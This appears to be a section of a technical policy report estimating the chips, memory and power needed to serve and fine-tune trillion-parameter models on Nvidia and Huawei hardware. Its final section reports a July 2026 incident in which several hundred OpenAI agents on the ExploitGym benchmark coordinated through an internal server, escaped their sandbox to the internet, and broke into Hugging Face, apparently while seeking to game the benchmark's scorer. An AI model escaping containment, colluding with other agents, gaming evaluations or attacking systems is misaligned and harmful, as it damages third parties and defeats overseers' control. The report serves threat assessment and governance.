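DeepSeek ran prefill on some servers and decode on others. A prefill server processed about 73,700 input tokens a second, including those read from the cache, and a decode server generated about 14,800, or 1,850 per chip. At these speeds, the day's input would keep about 95 servers busy and its output about 131. The total of about 226 servers almost exactly matches the reported average, which suggests the figures are consistent. The split between prefill and decode also means that the sessions were concentrated on about 1,050 decode chips, at 88 sessions per chip.

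At night, when fewer people used the service, DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training. The same machines can therefore be used for both inference and training.

### Why a larger group writes more per chip

Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has 256 selectable experts and sends every token to eight of them. An expert therefore processes, on average, one in 32 of the tokens in a batch, so the batch must be very large for each read of the expert's weights to be shared among many tokens.

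An operator with two servers (16 chips) running 88 sessions per chip would process about 1,400 tokens in each decoding step, and each expert would get 44 of them. Each chip would hold 16 selectable experts per layer, plus a copy of the shared expert that all tokens use, and would have to read about 44 GB of weights per step. DeepSeek's decode groups had 144 chips. With the same 88 sessions per chip, a step handles about 12,700 tokens and each expert gets about 400. Each chip holds only two selectable experts per layer and the shared one, so it reads about 8 GB (own calculations, dividing the model's weights evenly among the experts).

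The larger group also leaves more memory for sessions. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on planning such systems, puts the KV cache of a model of this design, with the same 61 layers as V3, at 70 KB per token. That is twice Epoch AI's figure for K2.6, which is consistent with storing each value in two bytes instead of one. At DeepSeek's average context of 4,989 tokens, the cache takes about 350 MB per session, or 31 GB for 88 sessions. In the 16-chip arrangement, experts and cache would take up 75 of each chip's 80 GB, before counting the attention layers. In the 144-chip group, they take up 39 GB.

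The drawback is traffic between chips, because in every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and the results must travel back. DeepSeek hid much of the resulting delay by splitting each batch in two, so that the chips could compute one half while the other half's data was in transit. It also kept 32 extra copies of experts, because a chip with a popular expert would otherwise fall behind and hold up the whole group. Even with this overhead, output per server rises as more servers share the experts. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), an analysis by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes the same pattern.

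Separating prefill from decode helps for a different reason. If the same chips do both, a long prompt can noticeably delay output for everyone already receiving text. Using separate groups prevents this delay and lets the operator arrange each group to suit its job. DeepSeek used groups of 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode. The two jobs also favour different chips. *Think Before You Grid-Search* compares the H100 with the H20, which has much less arithmetic speed. The H20 is much slower at prefill, but its lower arithmetic speed hardly affects decode with 64 sessions, which depends on memory traffic.

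At DeepSeek's mix of input and output, 18 decode servers need about 13 prefill servers to keep them supplied, so the smallest complete version of this arrangement has about 250 chips (own calculation). An operator can run the model on two servers and get the same answers, but each answer costs more.

This matters more to a large service than to a small group of users. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, gives DeepSeek's own estimate of the day's cost as $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. Divided among 93,000 sessions, that is about four cents per session per hour. A company with tens of thousands of users has good reason to pursue such savings. Someone running 300 sessions ten times less efficiently would pay about $120 an hour (own calculation), which is unlikely to deter anyone with a serious purpose.

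### The same output from five racks

In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, an operator can spread experts across many chips within one rack. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's tests of this with DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro. In the first runs, at settings that favour total output over speed per user, a GB200 rack achieved up to five times the performance of B200 chips, which are similar but come in servers of eight. On the later GB300 rack, much of the improvement came from widening the decode groups from eight chips to 16 and giving them more prefill capacity.

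Software improvements alone also raised output substantially. Shan and colleagues found that in the six weeks after V4's release, B200 servers went from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt with the same chips and power supply. A limit on chips set in April would therefore have allowed about two-thirds more output by June.

Epoch AI's model of K2.6, which supplied many of the formulas above, estimates a full rack's performance. It assumes prompts of 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens, and at least 35 tokens a second for each user, counting the time spent processing the prompt. It also assumes that the same chips handle prefill and decode, processing prompts in pieces during decode, when their arithmetic units would otherwise be mostly idle.

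The theoretical estimate for a GB200 rack is about 640,000 output tokens a second with the shortest prompts. Correcting for the efficiency of real machines lowers it to about 400,000. The corrected figure is an extrapolation, because even the highest-throughput benchmark runs used for the correction had far fewer chips than a full rack.

If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, each chip generates about 5,600 tokens a second, five times the average in DeepSeek's 2025 fleet. Five such racks (360 chips) would match the output of DeepSeek's 1,814 H800s (own calculation). The comparison somewhat favors the racks because K2.6 has fewer active parameters than V3 and uses 4-bit weights. But Epoch AI also assumes eight input tokens per output token, while DeepSeek's users sent fewer than four, which partly offsets that advantage.

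Epoch AI counts 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. Dividing its combined output totals for these racks by 48,000 gives the average output per rack, and dividing that by 35 gives the number of sessions an average rack can serve (own calculation).

| Prompt length | All racks, tokens a second | One rack, tokens a second | Sessions per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 417,000 | 12,000 |
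| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10,400 | 300 |

The published totals are rounded, so the first row could easily be a tenth too low. The session counts also depend on the chosen speed, because an operator who accepts slower agents can run more of them. Before correcting for real hardware, Epoch AI finds that total output with the shortest prompts stops growing at about 870 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, adding requests only divides the same output among more users.

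### Why long prompts are so expensive

From the top row to the bottom, the prompt gets 16 times longer and output falls by a factor of 40. Memory isn't the limit, because a GB200 rack could hold about 2,800 sessions of 128,000 tokens, nearly ten times as many as it can serve at 35 tokens a second (own calculation).

Most of the computation goes into processing the prompt. Applying the model's weights to 16 times as many tokens takes 16 times the arithmetic, but attention takes 256 times as much, because each token also has 16 times as many tokens before it.

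The table shows the arithmetic for one request on a GB200 rack (own calculation from Epoch AI's formulas). The calculation assumes that half of the prompt precedes each token on average and that 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the 4-bit speed. It starts from Epoch AI's figure of 0.5 milliseconds for writing after an 8,000-token prompt.

| Work per request | 8,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
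|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: applying weights | 0.7 ms | 2.2 ms | 11 ms |
| Reading: attention | 0.2 ms | 1.7 ms | 45 ms |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5 ms | 1.3 ms | 6 ms |
| Total | 1.4 ms | 5.3 ms | 63 ms |
| Output per rack at 65% of rated arithmetic speed | 470,000 a second | 120,000 a second | 10,000 a second |

The last row is very close to the averages derived from Epoch AI's totals, so this simple account probably captures most of the full model's behavior. With the longest prompts, nine-tenths of the rack's arithmetic goes to processing the prompts.

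### Agents rarely read everything twice

Most of that nine-tenths is avoidable for an agent. Epoch AI notes that it treats each request as a single turn, so its rack processes 128,000 tokens from scratch, generates 1,000, and starts again with a different prompt. An agent in the middle of a task sends nearly the same text at every turn, so an operator who has kept the KV cache has to process only the small amount of new text.

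Recent measurements suggest that agents reuse most of their context. *h1* (2026), a paper on agents that prove mathematical theorems, reports the share of input tokens that came from cache. For Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, the share was 97 percent on one set of problems. It was 94 to 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 55 to 70 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each company decides how long to keep a cache, so the differences may reflect the services as much as the agents. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports cache hit rates of up to 80 to 90 percent in production at the Chinese company Alibaba, across a chat service, a customer-service system and an internal coding agent. Epoch AI assumes an 80 percent hit rate when it converts engineers' spending on AI into tokens, but not when it estimates what the racks can produce.

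With 90 percent of a 128,000-token prompt in the cache, the work per request falls from 63 to about 16 milliseconds. This is more than a tenth of the original work because the new tokens come at the end and must still be compared with everything before them, and generating the output takes as long as before. The rack would then generate about 40,000 tokens a second and serve about 1,150 sessions instead of 300 (own calculation, assuming that speculative decoding keeps memory bandwidth from becoming the limit). This seems the better of the two estimates for long-running agents.

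Newer models should do even better. According to Shan and colleagues, V4's attention merges the stored entries for groups of tokens and, in some layers, uses only a selection of them. This shrinks the cache fiftyfold at a context of a million tokens. The steep fall in the tables comes from K2.6's design, and an operator can avoid some of it by changing models.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix384

All the systems described so far use Nvidia chips. Huawei designs and sells its own accelerators, so American suppliers can't withhold them. Its large systems show how well a frontier-scale model runs without Nvidia chips.

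CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910 chips on one fast network. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that each decode chip generated 1,943 tokens a second running DeepSeek-R1, with a context of about 4,000 tokens and less than 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850 each in daily service. A manufacturer's benchmark should beat a production average, so the small lead is weak evidence that Huawei's system is faster, but the two were clearly comparable.

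The design spreads experts about as widely as possible. A decode group typically has 160 chips with two processors each, and each of the 320 processors holds a single expert per layer. Prefill runs on separate groups of 16 chips.

Zuo and colleagues also measured how faster responses reduce a chip's total output. When they tightened the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second per chip. At the tighter limit, each session runs more than three times as fast, but a chip serves only about eight sessions instead of about 97 (own calculation).

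Each chip processes about 6,700 prompt tokens a second during prefill. At the DeepSeek fleet's ratio of new input to output, around 260 of the 384 chips would generate output and 120 would process prompts. The system would then generate about 510,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 25,000 sessions at 20 tokens a second (own calculation, assuming that the operator can divide the chips freely). SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as a GB200 rack.

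Huawei has kept connecting more chips to make up for weaker ones. 聯合新聞網's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套* (2026), a report from Taiwan, explains that a single Ascend chip can't compete directly with Nvidia's because Huawei lacks access to the most advanced manufacturing. In July 2026, Huawei exhibited the successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 1,024 connected chips. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that the full version has 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and occupies about 1,000 square metres.

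According to Huawei's own figures, these systems are in use. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers had more than 1,000 of the 910-series systems by September, up from about 750 in July. At 384 chips per system, that would be about 384,000 chips. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) adds that the 950 system had entered large-scale commercial use. Huawei says its next system, based on chips due in early 2027, will handle models of up to 10 trillion parameters, the top of the range suggested for today's closed models.

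The split between prefill and decode now extends to chip design. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, a cheaper one for prefill and one with faster memory for decode and training. Huawei's software has also caught up. DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from the day it released V4, according to Shan and colleagues, whereas only Nvidia's software had been ready for V3 and R1.

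Foreign customers can rent some of this capacity. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a $150 million cluster for users abroad, built with the decode version, began operating in China in November. An operator outside China may therefore be able to use Huawei hardware without importing it, through a cloud subject to a different government.

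### Chips, power and sessions

The table compares the systems. The power figures are rough and measure different things. The figure for DeepSeek's fleet covers only the chips, at the 700 watts Nvidia gives for the H200. The figure for the Nvidia rack assumes 2.17 kilowatts for each of its 72 chips, which is what Shan and colleagues use for a B200 with its share of cooling and everything else in the data centre. Sessions run at about 20 tokens a second on the DeepSeek and Huawei systems and 35 on the Nvidia rack.

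| System and model | Chips | Power | Context per session | Simultaneous sessions | Sessions per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's fleet, V3 and R1 | 1,814 | 1.3 MW | 5,000 tokens | 93,000 | 51 |
| CloudMatrix384, R1 | 384 | 560 kW | 4,000 tokens | 25,000 | 65 |
| Nvidia rack, K2.6 | 72 | 160 kW | 8,000 tokens | 12,000 | 165 |
| Nvidia rack, K2.6 | 72 | 160 kW | 25,000 tokens | 3,600 | 50 |
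| Nvidia rack, K2.6, nothing cached | 72 | 160 kW | 128,000 tokens | 300 | 4 |
| Nvidia rack, K2.6, 90% cached | 72 | 160 kW | 128,000 tokens | 1,150 | 16 |

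## Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model

To make a model better at a particular job, an operator can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples or tasks. Unlike running the model, fine-tuning changes its weights. It also takes more memory, because the chips have to store several more numbers for every weight they train.

### Sixteen bytes for every weight

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and the software measures the error in its predictions. The backward pass then works back through the layers, calculating a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, a program called the optimizer adjusts the weights.

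The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages, called moments, for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It uses them to set the size of each adjustment. Many adjustments are so small that a 16-bit weight would round them away, so the software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight. The bytes add up as follows in the common mixed-precision setup.

| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
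|---|---|
| Working copy, 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient, 16 bits | 2 |
| Master copy, 32 bits | 4 |
| Two moments, 32 bits each | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

Fully fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model therefore takes 16 TB of memory, which fills 200 H100s, while just holding the model at 16 bits takes 25. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a similar ratio, with full fine-tuning usually requiring about ten times as many accelerators as running the model.

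The count also agrees with practice. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) puts the minimum for training all of Kimi K2 Thinking at 288 A100s, the H100's predecessor, with 80 GB of memory each. Of these, 256 do the training and the other 32 run the model. The 256 training GPUs have 20.5 TB of memory in total. The model's 1.04 trillion parameters take up 16.6 TB at 16 bytes each, which leaves about 4 TB for everything else (own calculation).

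Fine-tuning can take less than 16 bytes per parameter. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, fine-tunes all 2.8 trillion parameters of K3. They store the moments at 16 bits and pass the gradients to Adam in small pieces, which avoids a second full-size copy. The weights, master copy and moments then take 10 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB (own calculation), exactly the size they give for a saved training state. They also keep the master copy and the moments in the servers' ordinary memory, since Adam needs them only once per step. For a trillion-parameter model at the standard 16 bytes, doing this would put 12 TB in ordinary memory and leave 4 TB on the accelerators, enough to fill 50 H100s (own calculation).

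These counts leave out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the chips must keep for the backward pass. Activations grow with the amount of text, not the number of weights. In K3, a straightforward version of one operation kept more than 100 GB of activations on each chip at about 100,000 tokens per chip. Feng and Bertoncini rewrote the operation to keep only its input and recompute the rest, which saved about 90 GB, a third of a B300's memory. Prime Intellect, which makes training software, reports in *RL at 1T Scale* that activations use more memory than anything else at 131,000 tokens and above.

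### Training a small addition instead

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory cost. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a pair of small matrices beside each large one:

*new matrix = fixed matrix + scaling factor × B × A*

If the fixed matrix has *m* rows and *n* columns, B has *m* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, determines the size of the addition, called an adapter. A typical expert matrix in K2.6 is 7,168 by 2,048, or 14.7 million weights. At rank 32, its adapter has about 295,000 weights, 2 percent as many. Adapters on all the experts total about 20 billion parameters (own calculation from Moonshot AI's listed dimensions). Jiang gives a larger figure, 32 billion, for Kimi K2 at the same rank. Using that figure would add about 0.2 TB to each LoRA total in the table below.

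Only the adapter needs 16 bytes per parameter. The fixed weights don't need a master copy, optimizer moments or stored gradients, and the operator can quantize them. The table compares the options for a trillion-parameter model. The figures are this report's own calculations and assume a 20-billion-parameter adapter. They use K2.6's actual file size for the 4-bit row and exclude memory for activations.

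| Method | Fixed weights | Trained part | Total | H100s | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 16 TB | 16 TB | 200 | 114 |
| LoRA, fixed weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 0.33 TB | 2.33 TB | 30 | 17 |
| LoRA, fixed weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 0.33 TB | 1.33 TB | 17 | 10 |
| LoRA, fixed weights at 4 bits | 0.6 TB | 0.33 TB | 0.93 TB | 12 | 7 |

With 4-bit weights, a server of eight H200s would have about 200 GB left for activations, so the usual machine for running K2.6 can probably also fine-tune it on fairly short texts. A smaller adapter makes this easier. In experiments with a mixture-of-experts model, Thinking Machines Lab divided the adapter's rank by the number of active experts. For K2.6, that would reduce the rank for each expert from 32 to 4 and the trained part from 0.33 TB to 0.04 TB.

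Software can easily undo the saving. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes training an adapter for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on eight B200s. The 4-bit weights should have taken about 55 GB per chip but took 110 GB, because Nvidia's software stored a second copy arranged for the backward pass. The engineers removed the second copy, which slowed the backward pass. Training still ran out of memory whenever the model produced an unusually long attempt, until they capped the length.

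Extra adapters add little to the memory needed once the fixed weights are loaded. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a training program, describes an experimental mode that trains several adapters at once around one shared model, each with its own data and goal. At rank 4 per expert, a finished K2.6 adapter would take up about 5 GB at 16 bits, roughly the same as the cache for one 128,000-token session (own calculation).

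### How long the arithmetic takes

The standard estimate for training is

*operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens*

The forward pass uses two of the six operations, the same two as when running the model. The backward pass uses the other four because it carries the error back to the previous layer and calculates the weight's gradient.

K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so training it on a billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The draft treaty discussed later would cap post-training at 10^23 operations, roughly 500 times as many. Sixteen H100s would need 3.4 hours at full rated speed, or about 10 hours at a more realistic third of that speed (own calculation).

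A billion tokens is a large dataset for fine-tuning. The largest dataset in a test by Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, had 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, or about 180 million tokens.

LoRA should be faster, since the software can skip the gradients of the fixed weights and do about four operations instead of six. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab experiments, also puts LoRA's compute at about 67 percent of that for full fine-tuning. But the formula leaves out attention, which adds about an eighth for texts of 8,000 tokens and roughly triples the total at 128,000 (own calculation, assuming each token attends to half the text on average). Even at that length, sixteen H100s would finish full fine-tuning in about 30 hours, if the model fitted on them.

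Memory, rather than computing time, is the barrier to modest fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needs 200 H100s to hold the model, and those chips would process a billion short-text tokens in about 50 minutes. With a much larger dataset, computing time becomes a barrier too. Sixteen H100s would take six weeks to process a hundred billion tokens (own calculations, both at a third of rated speed).

### What an adapter can learn

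LoRA's savings are useful only if an adapter can learn what full fine-tuning would teach. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with ranks from 1 to 512 and the best learning rate for each. In supervised fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. When a dataset held more than an adapter could store, learning slowed, first at the lowest ranks. Baseten found the same pattern when training models to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, while ranks 8 and above kept up.

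A bigger model also has a bigger adapter at the same rank. At rank 32, an adapter for K2.6 would have about 20 parameters for every token in the billion-token example. The adapter's capacity probably wouldn't be the limit in that case, although this extrapolates from much smaller models.

Thinking Machines Lab also found that large batches sometimes worsen LoRA's results more than those of full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank doesn't help. In its tests, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the layers that contain the experts. An operator therefore can't save much memory by leaving out the experts, which have most of the weights, without getting worse results.

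LoRA compares best with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. LoRA matched full fine-tuning there even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information each score provides, since an attempt can be thousands of tokens long but its score conveys only about one bit. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each gave about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters to store them in. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites similar findings, including one in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on human feedback.

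Some evidence suggests that LoRA and full fine-tuning are not equivalent. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Ericsson, 2024) summarises experiments by Biderman and colleagues in which LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, though the gap varied with the subject and the amount of training. LoRA also forgot less of the model's existing knowledge, which many operators would count as an advantage. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA falls short on very large datasets, where fine-tuning starts to resemble the original training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so two models that score equally on the trained task could behave differently on other tasks.

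Almost all of these comparisons use models far below a trillion parameters, because running them at full size is so expensive. In one exception, from December 2025, the company Mind Lab used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for Kimi K2 on 64 H800s. KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* reports results close to those of full training with about a tenth of the resources. On the current evidence, somebody who wants to improve a model's existing skill can probably use LoRA and lose little. The 200 chips, or a good deal of ordinary memory, might still be worth using to teach a model a very large body of new material.

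### Runs at this scale

The largest published LoRA run with a clear hardware count fine-tuned Kimi K3. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes using 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to train a rank-32 adapter on mathematics problems. After 12 hours, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 13 of 30 problems to 23. Some of this gain may come from shorter answers, because the test counted any solution longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong.

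The run had 60 steps of 64 attempts, so the model trained on fewer than 16 million tokens of its own answers. Even 64 H100s at full speed would finish the training arithmetic in under three minutes (own calculation, excluding prompts). Nearly all of the 12 hours must have gone to other work, such as generating the attempts and switching between jobs. Generating attempts used up to about 225 GiB of each chip's 277 GiB of memory, and training used about 155 GiB, so the two jobs had to alternate.

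A single server may be enough to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model. SphereLab, a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, says it has trained K2.6 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B200s using *Orbit*, its program for reinforcement learning with adapters on 4-bit and 8-bit models. According to xyzlabs's *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, K2.6 improved on its test tasks over about 200 steps. V4 Pro trained stably but hardly improved, because it was already good at the tasks. These are the developers' own results, so they are better evidence that the training fits on one server than that it works well.

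The cheapest setup keeps most of the model in ordinary memory. KTransformers, the program that can run K2.6 with one graphics card, can also train an adapter for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 with 70 GB of accelerator memory and 1.3 TB of ordinary memory. The weights take up 1.3 TB at 16 bits each, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 2 TB. KTransformers has since roughly halved its use of ordinary memory. Its developers used two to four RTX 4090 gaming cards to adapt very large models to a style of dialogue, a tone of translation and medical questions within hours. These changes are fairly easy to teach, and the approach would be much slower for long attempts at difficult tasks.

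Some companies still train every weight. Feng and Bertoncini did so with K3 on a long programming task, and after 50 steps in one day it matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) shows that this doesn't depend on Nvidia, describing full-parameter training of DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's CloudMatrix384. At 16 bytes per parameter, training V4 Pro would take up about 26 TB, roughly half of the system's memory (own calculation, at 128 GB per chip).

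### Why long tasks need their own inference fleet

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a finished set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model generates attempts as it goes and is trained on them. According to the PyTorch project, which develops a widely used AI library, memory bandwidth limits the generation stage, which is inference, while arithmetic speed limits the training stage. The best arrangement of chips for one stage is therefore a poor fit for the other.

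With short answers, the same chips can alternate between the two, as in the K3 run. With long tasks, they would spend too much time waiting. At 35 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 48 minutes, and adding servers does not shorten it. If a 200-step run waited for such an attempt at every step, it would last nearly a week, and the training chips would be idle for most of that time (own calculation). Tools add further delays. Prime Intellect reports that attempts at long programming tasks can take a few hours.

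Prime Intellect's solution is to run the two jobs on separate chips. One group generates many attempts at once, and the other trains the model on those that have finished. After each update, the first group receives the new weights and continues its unfinished attempts, but the software discards any that are too many versions behind. This setup trained GLM-5 on programming tasks of up to 131,000 tokens, using 224 H200 chips in 28 servers. Each step used 256 attempts and took less than five minutes. Prime Intellect says that inference is usually the bottleneck, and that the best serving groups often have 32 chips or more.

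The inference share can be much smaller. In Jiang's minimum setup for Kimi K2 Thinking, it is 32 of 288 chips, or a ninth, but that setup allows only 4,000 tokens of context. Longer attempts need more cache, and more of them must run at once to keep the trainer supplied.

Quantization saves chips here, as it does in ordinary serving. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) reports this saving for a model of about 1 TB. For K3, Feng and Bertoncini need one or two B300 servers at 4 bits and four at 16 bits. They found that the 4-bit model's predictions differed from the trainer's by about as much as the 16-bit model's did, so the smaller fleet apparently loses little accuracy.

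The inference machines don't have to be near the trainer. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated the attempts and one B200 did the training. The model's success rate on biomedical questions rose from 29 to 63 percent. The model had only 8.3 billion parameters, so each Mac could hold a complete copy. But for K2.6, each site would need a machine with room for all 595 GB of weights. With LoRA, each update would be about 5 GB for the rank-4 adapter, instead of 2 TB for a full set of 16-bit weights.

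## The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

The number of chips needed for a harmful operation depends partly on how many agents it takes. The best evidence on the number of agents comes from an accident in July 2026, when several hundred AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark on which Z.ai also reported results, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and many of the agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to cheat. They began leaving each other messages on an internal server meant for software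 downloads, and found a route from there to the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's systems through exposed credentials and software flaws.

The agents ran on OpenAI's hardware, and OpenAI could switch them off, so the incident isn't an example of a model running outside governed channels. It does show how large the workload of such an attack can be.

### Five days of activity

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The 1,200 were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched on the benchmark.

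Most of the attack took less than a day. An agent first found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and hundreds of others joined in around midday. OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on a single machine to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

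OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual account activity. The amount of computing the agents used was unlikely to have raised suspicion, because OpenAI had started their runs itself and expected them to be large.

OpenAI had some quantitative details removed from METR's report as commercially sensitive, so the agents' speed has to be estimated. METR says that many agents ran for several days and that their transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. An agent writing continuously at 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's rack estimates, produces about 3 million tokens a day. That speed is therefore at least plausible, although the transcripts also include text that the agents read.

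If all 700 agents had written at that speed for the 21 hours between the first break-in and the sudden stop, they would have produced about 1.9 billion tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot AI charges for K3's output, this would cost about $28,000, not counting the text they read (own calculation).

The investigation may well have cost more than that. METR used about $400,000 of free API credits over six days, mostly to have other AI agents read the transcripts. OpenAI eventually let METR process up to 400 million tokens a minute, about three-quarters of the rate at which DeepSeek's whole fleet processed and generated text in February 2025 (own calculation).

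### Chips for 700 agents

Someone running 700 such agents on their own hardware with a model like Kimi K2.6 would need 24,500 tokens a second, at 35 tokens a second per agent. The table converts this into chips, using the throughput per GB200 rack worked out earlier and 2.17 kilowatts per chip (own calculation).

| Assumptions about the 700 agents | GB200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens of context, nothing cached | 14 | 30 kW |
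| 128,000 tokens, nothing cached | 170 | 370 kW |
| 128,000 tokens, 90% cached | 44 | 95 kW |
| 128,000 tokens, 90% cached, agents wait for tools half the time | 22 | 48 kW |
| 128,000 tokens, 90% cached, 10 tokens a second | 21 | 46 kW |
| 128,000 tokens, 90% cached, a model with K3's active parameters | 140 | 300 kW |

The first two rows differ by a factor of twelve. The third row seems the best starting point, because agents that work for days tend to have long contexts that are mostly cached.

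The number falls further when agents wait for tools, because the chips can serve other agents during that time. Cyber work involves a lot of waiting, but the table's figure of one half is only a guess.

Slowing the agents down reduces the number of chips needed only until memory becomes the limit. At 10 tokens a second per agent, 13 chips could do the computation, but holding K2.6's weights and 700 long sessions, about 3.7 TB in total, requires 21. To use fewer, the operator would have to move waiting agents' caches to ordinary memory or shorten the contexts.

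A larger model, by contrast, would need more hardware. The last row assumes the computation grows in proportion to the active parameters, which is only roughly true because attention depends on other parts of the design. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of GPT-5.6 Sol isn't public either.

The smaller counts are also slightly too low, because a fifth of a rack would produce less per chip than the whole rack assumed here. But the 700 agents probably didn't all run at once, which would reduce the hardware needed. METR counted 533 that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began.

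An operator without a rack could use six ordinary servers with eight H200s each. With K2.6's weights loaded, each server would have room for about 118 long sessions, or about 700 across all six. The agents would run at only 5 to 10 tokens a second, depending on how well the software combines processing new input with generating output (own calculation, assuming 90 percent of the context is cached and using Epoch AI's fitted efficiency).

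That makes 48 H100-equivalents. Each GB200 chip performs roughly two and a half times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so the 14 in the first row equal about 35 H100s and the 170 in the second row equal about 430. All of these setups exceed the 16-H100 threshold in the draft treaty discussed later, and most would fit in a single room.

### Whether the attack needed so many agents

The 700 agents joined the attack because they had found the message board and expected the attack to help them. Nobody had assembled them as a team. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could fool the scoring program. They had not found a general way to do so by the end of the period METR studied.

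Individual agents made several of the decisive discoveries. One found working credentials on 10 July and the first way into the servers the next morning. Another was the first to run commands there. Hundreds of others then copied or extended these methods. An attacker who knew from the start what they wanted might have needed far fewer agents.

However, those few would be hard to choose in advance. If one agent in several hundred makes a discovery and nobody can predict which one, the operator has to run them all. Counting every agent that OpenAI launched seems too pessimistic, because most were busy with their own tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the fifth or so of the benchmark that no model had solved. Running all 20,000 at once with long, mostly cached contexts would take about 1,250 GB200 chips (own calculation).

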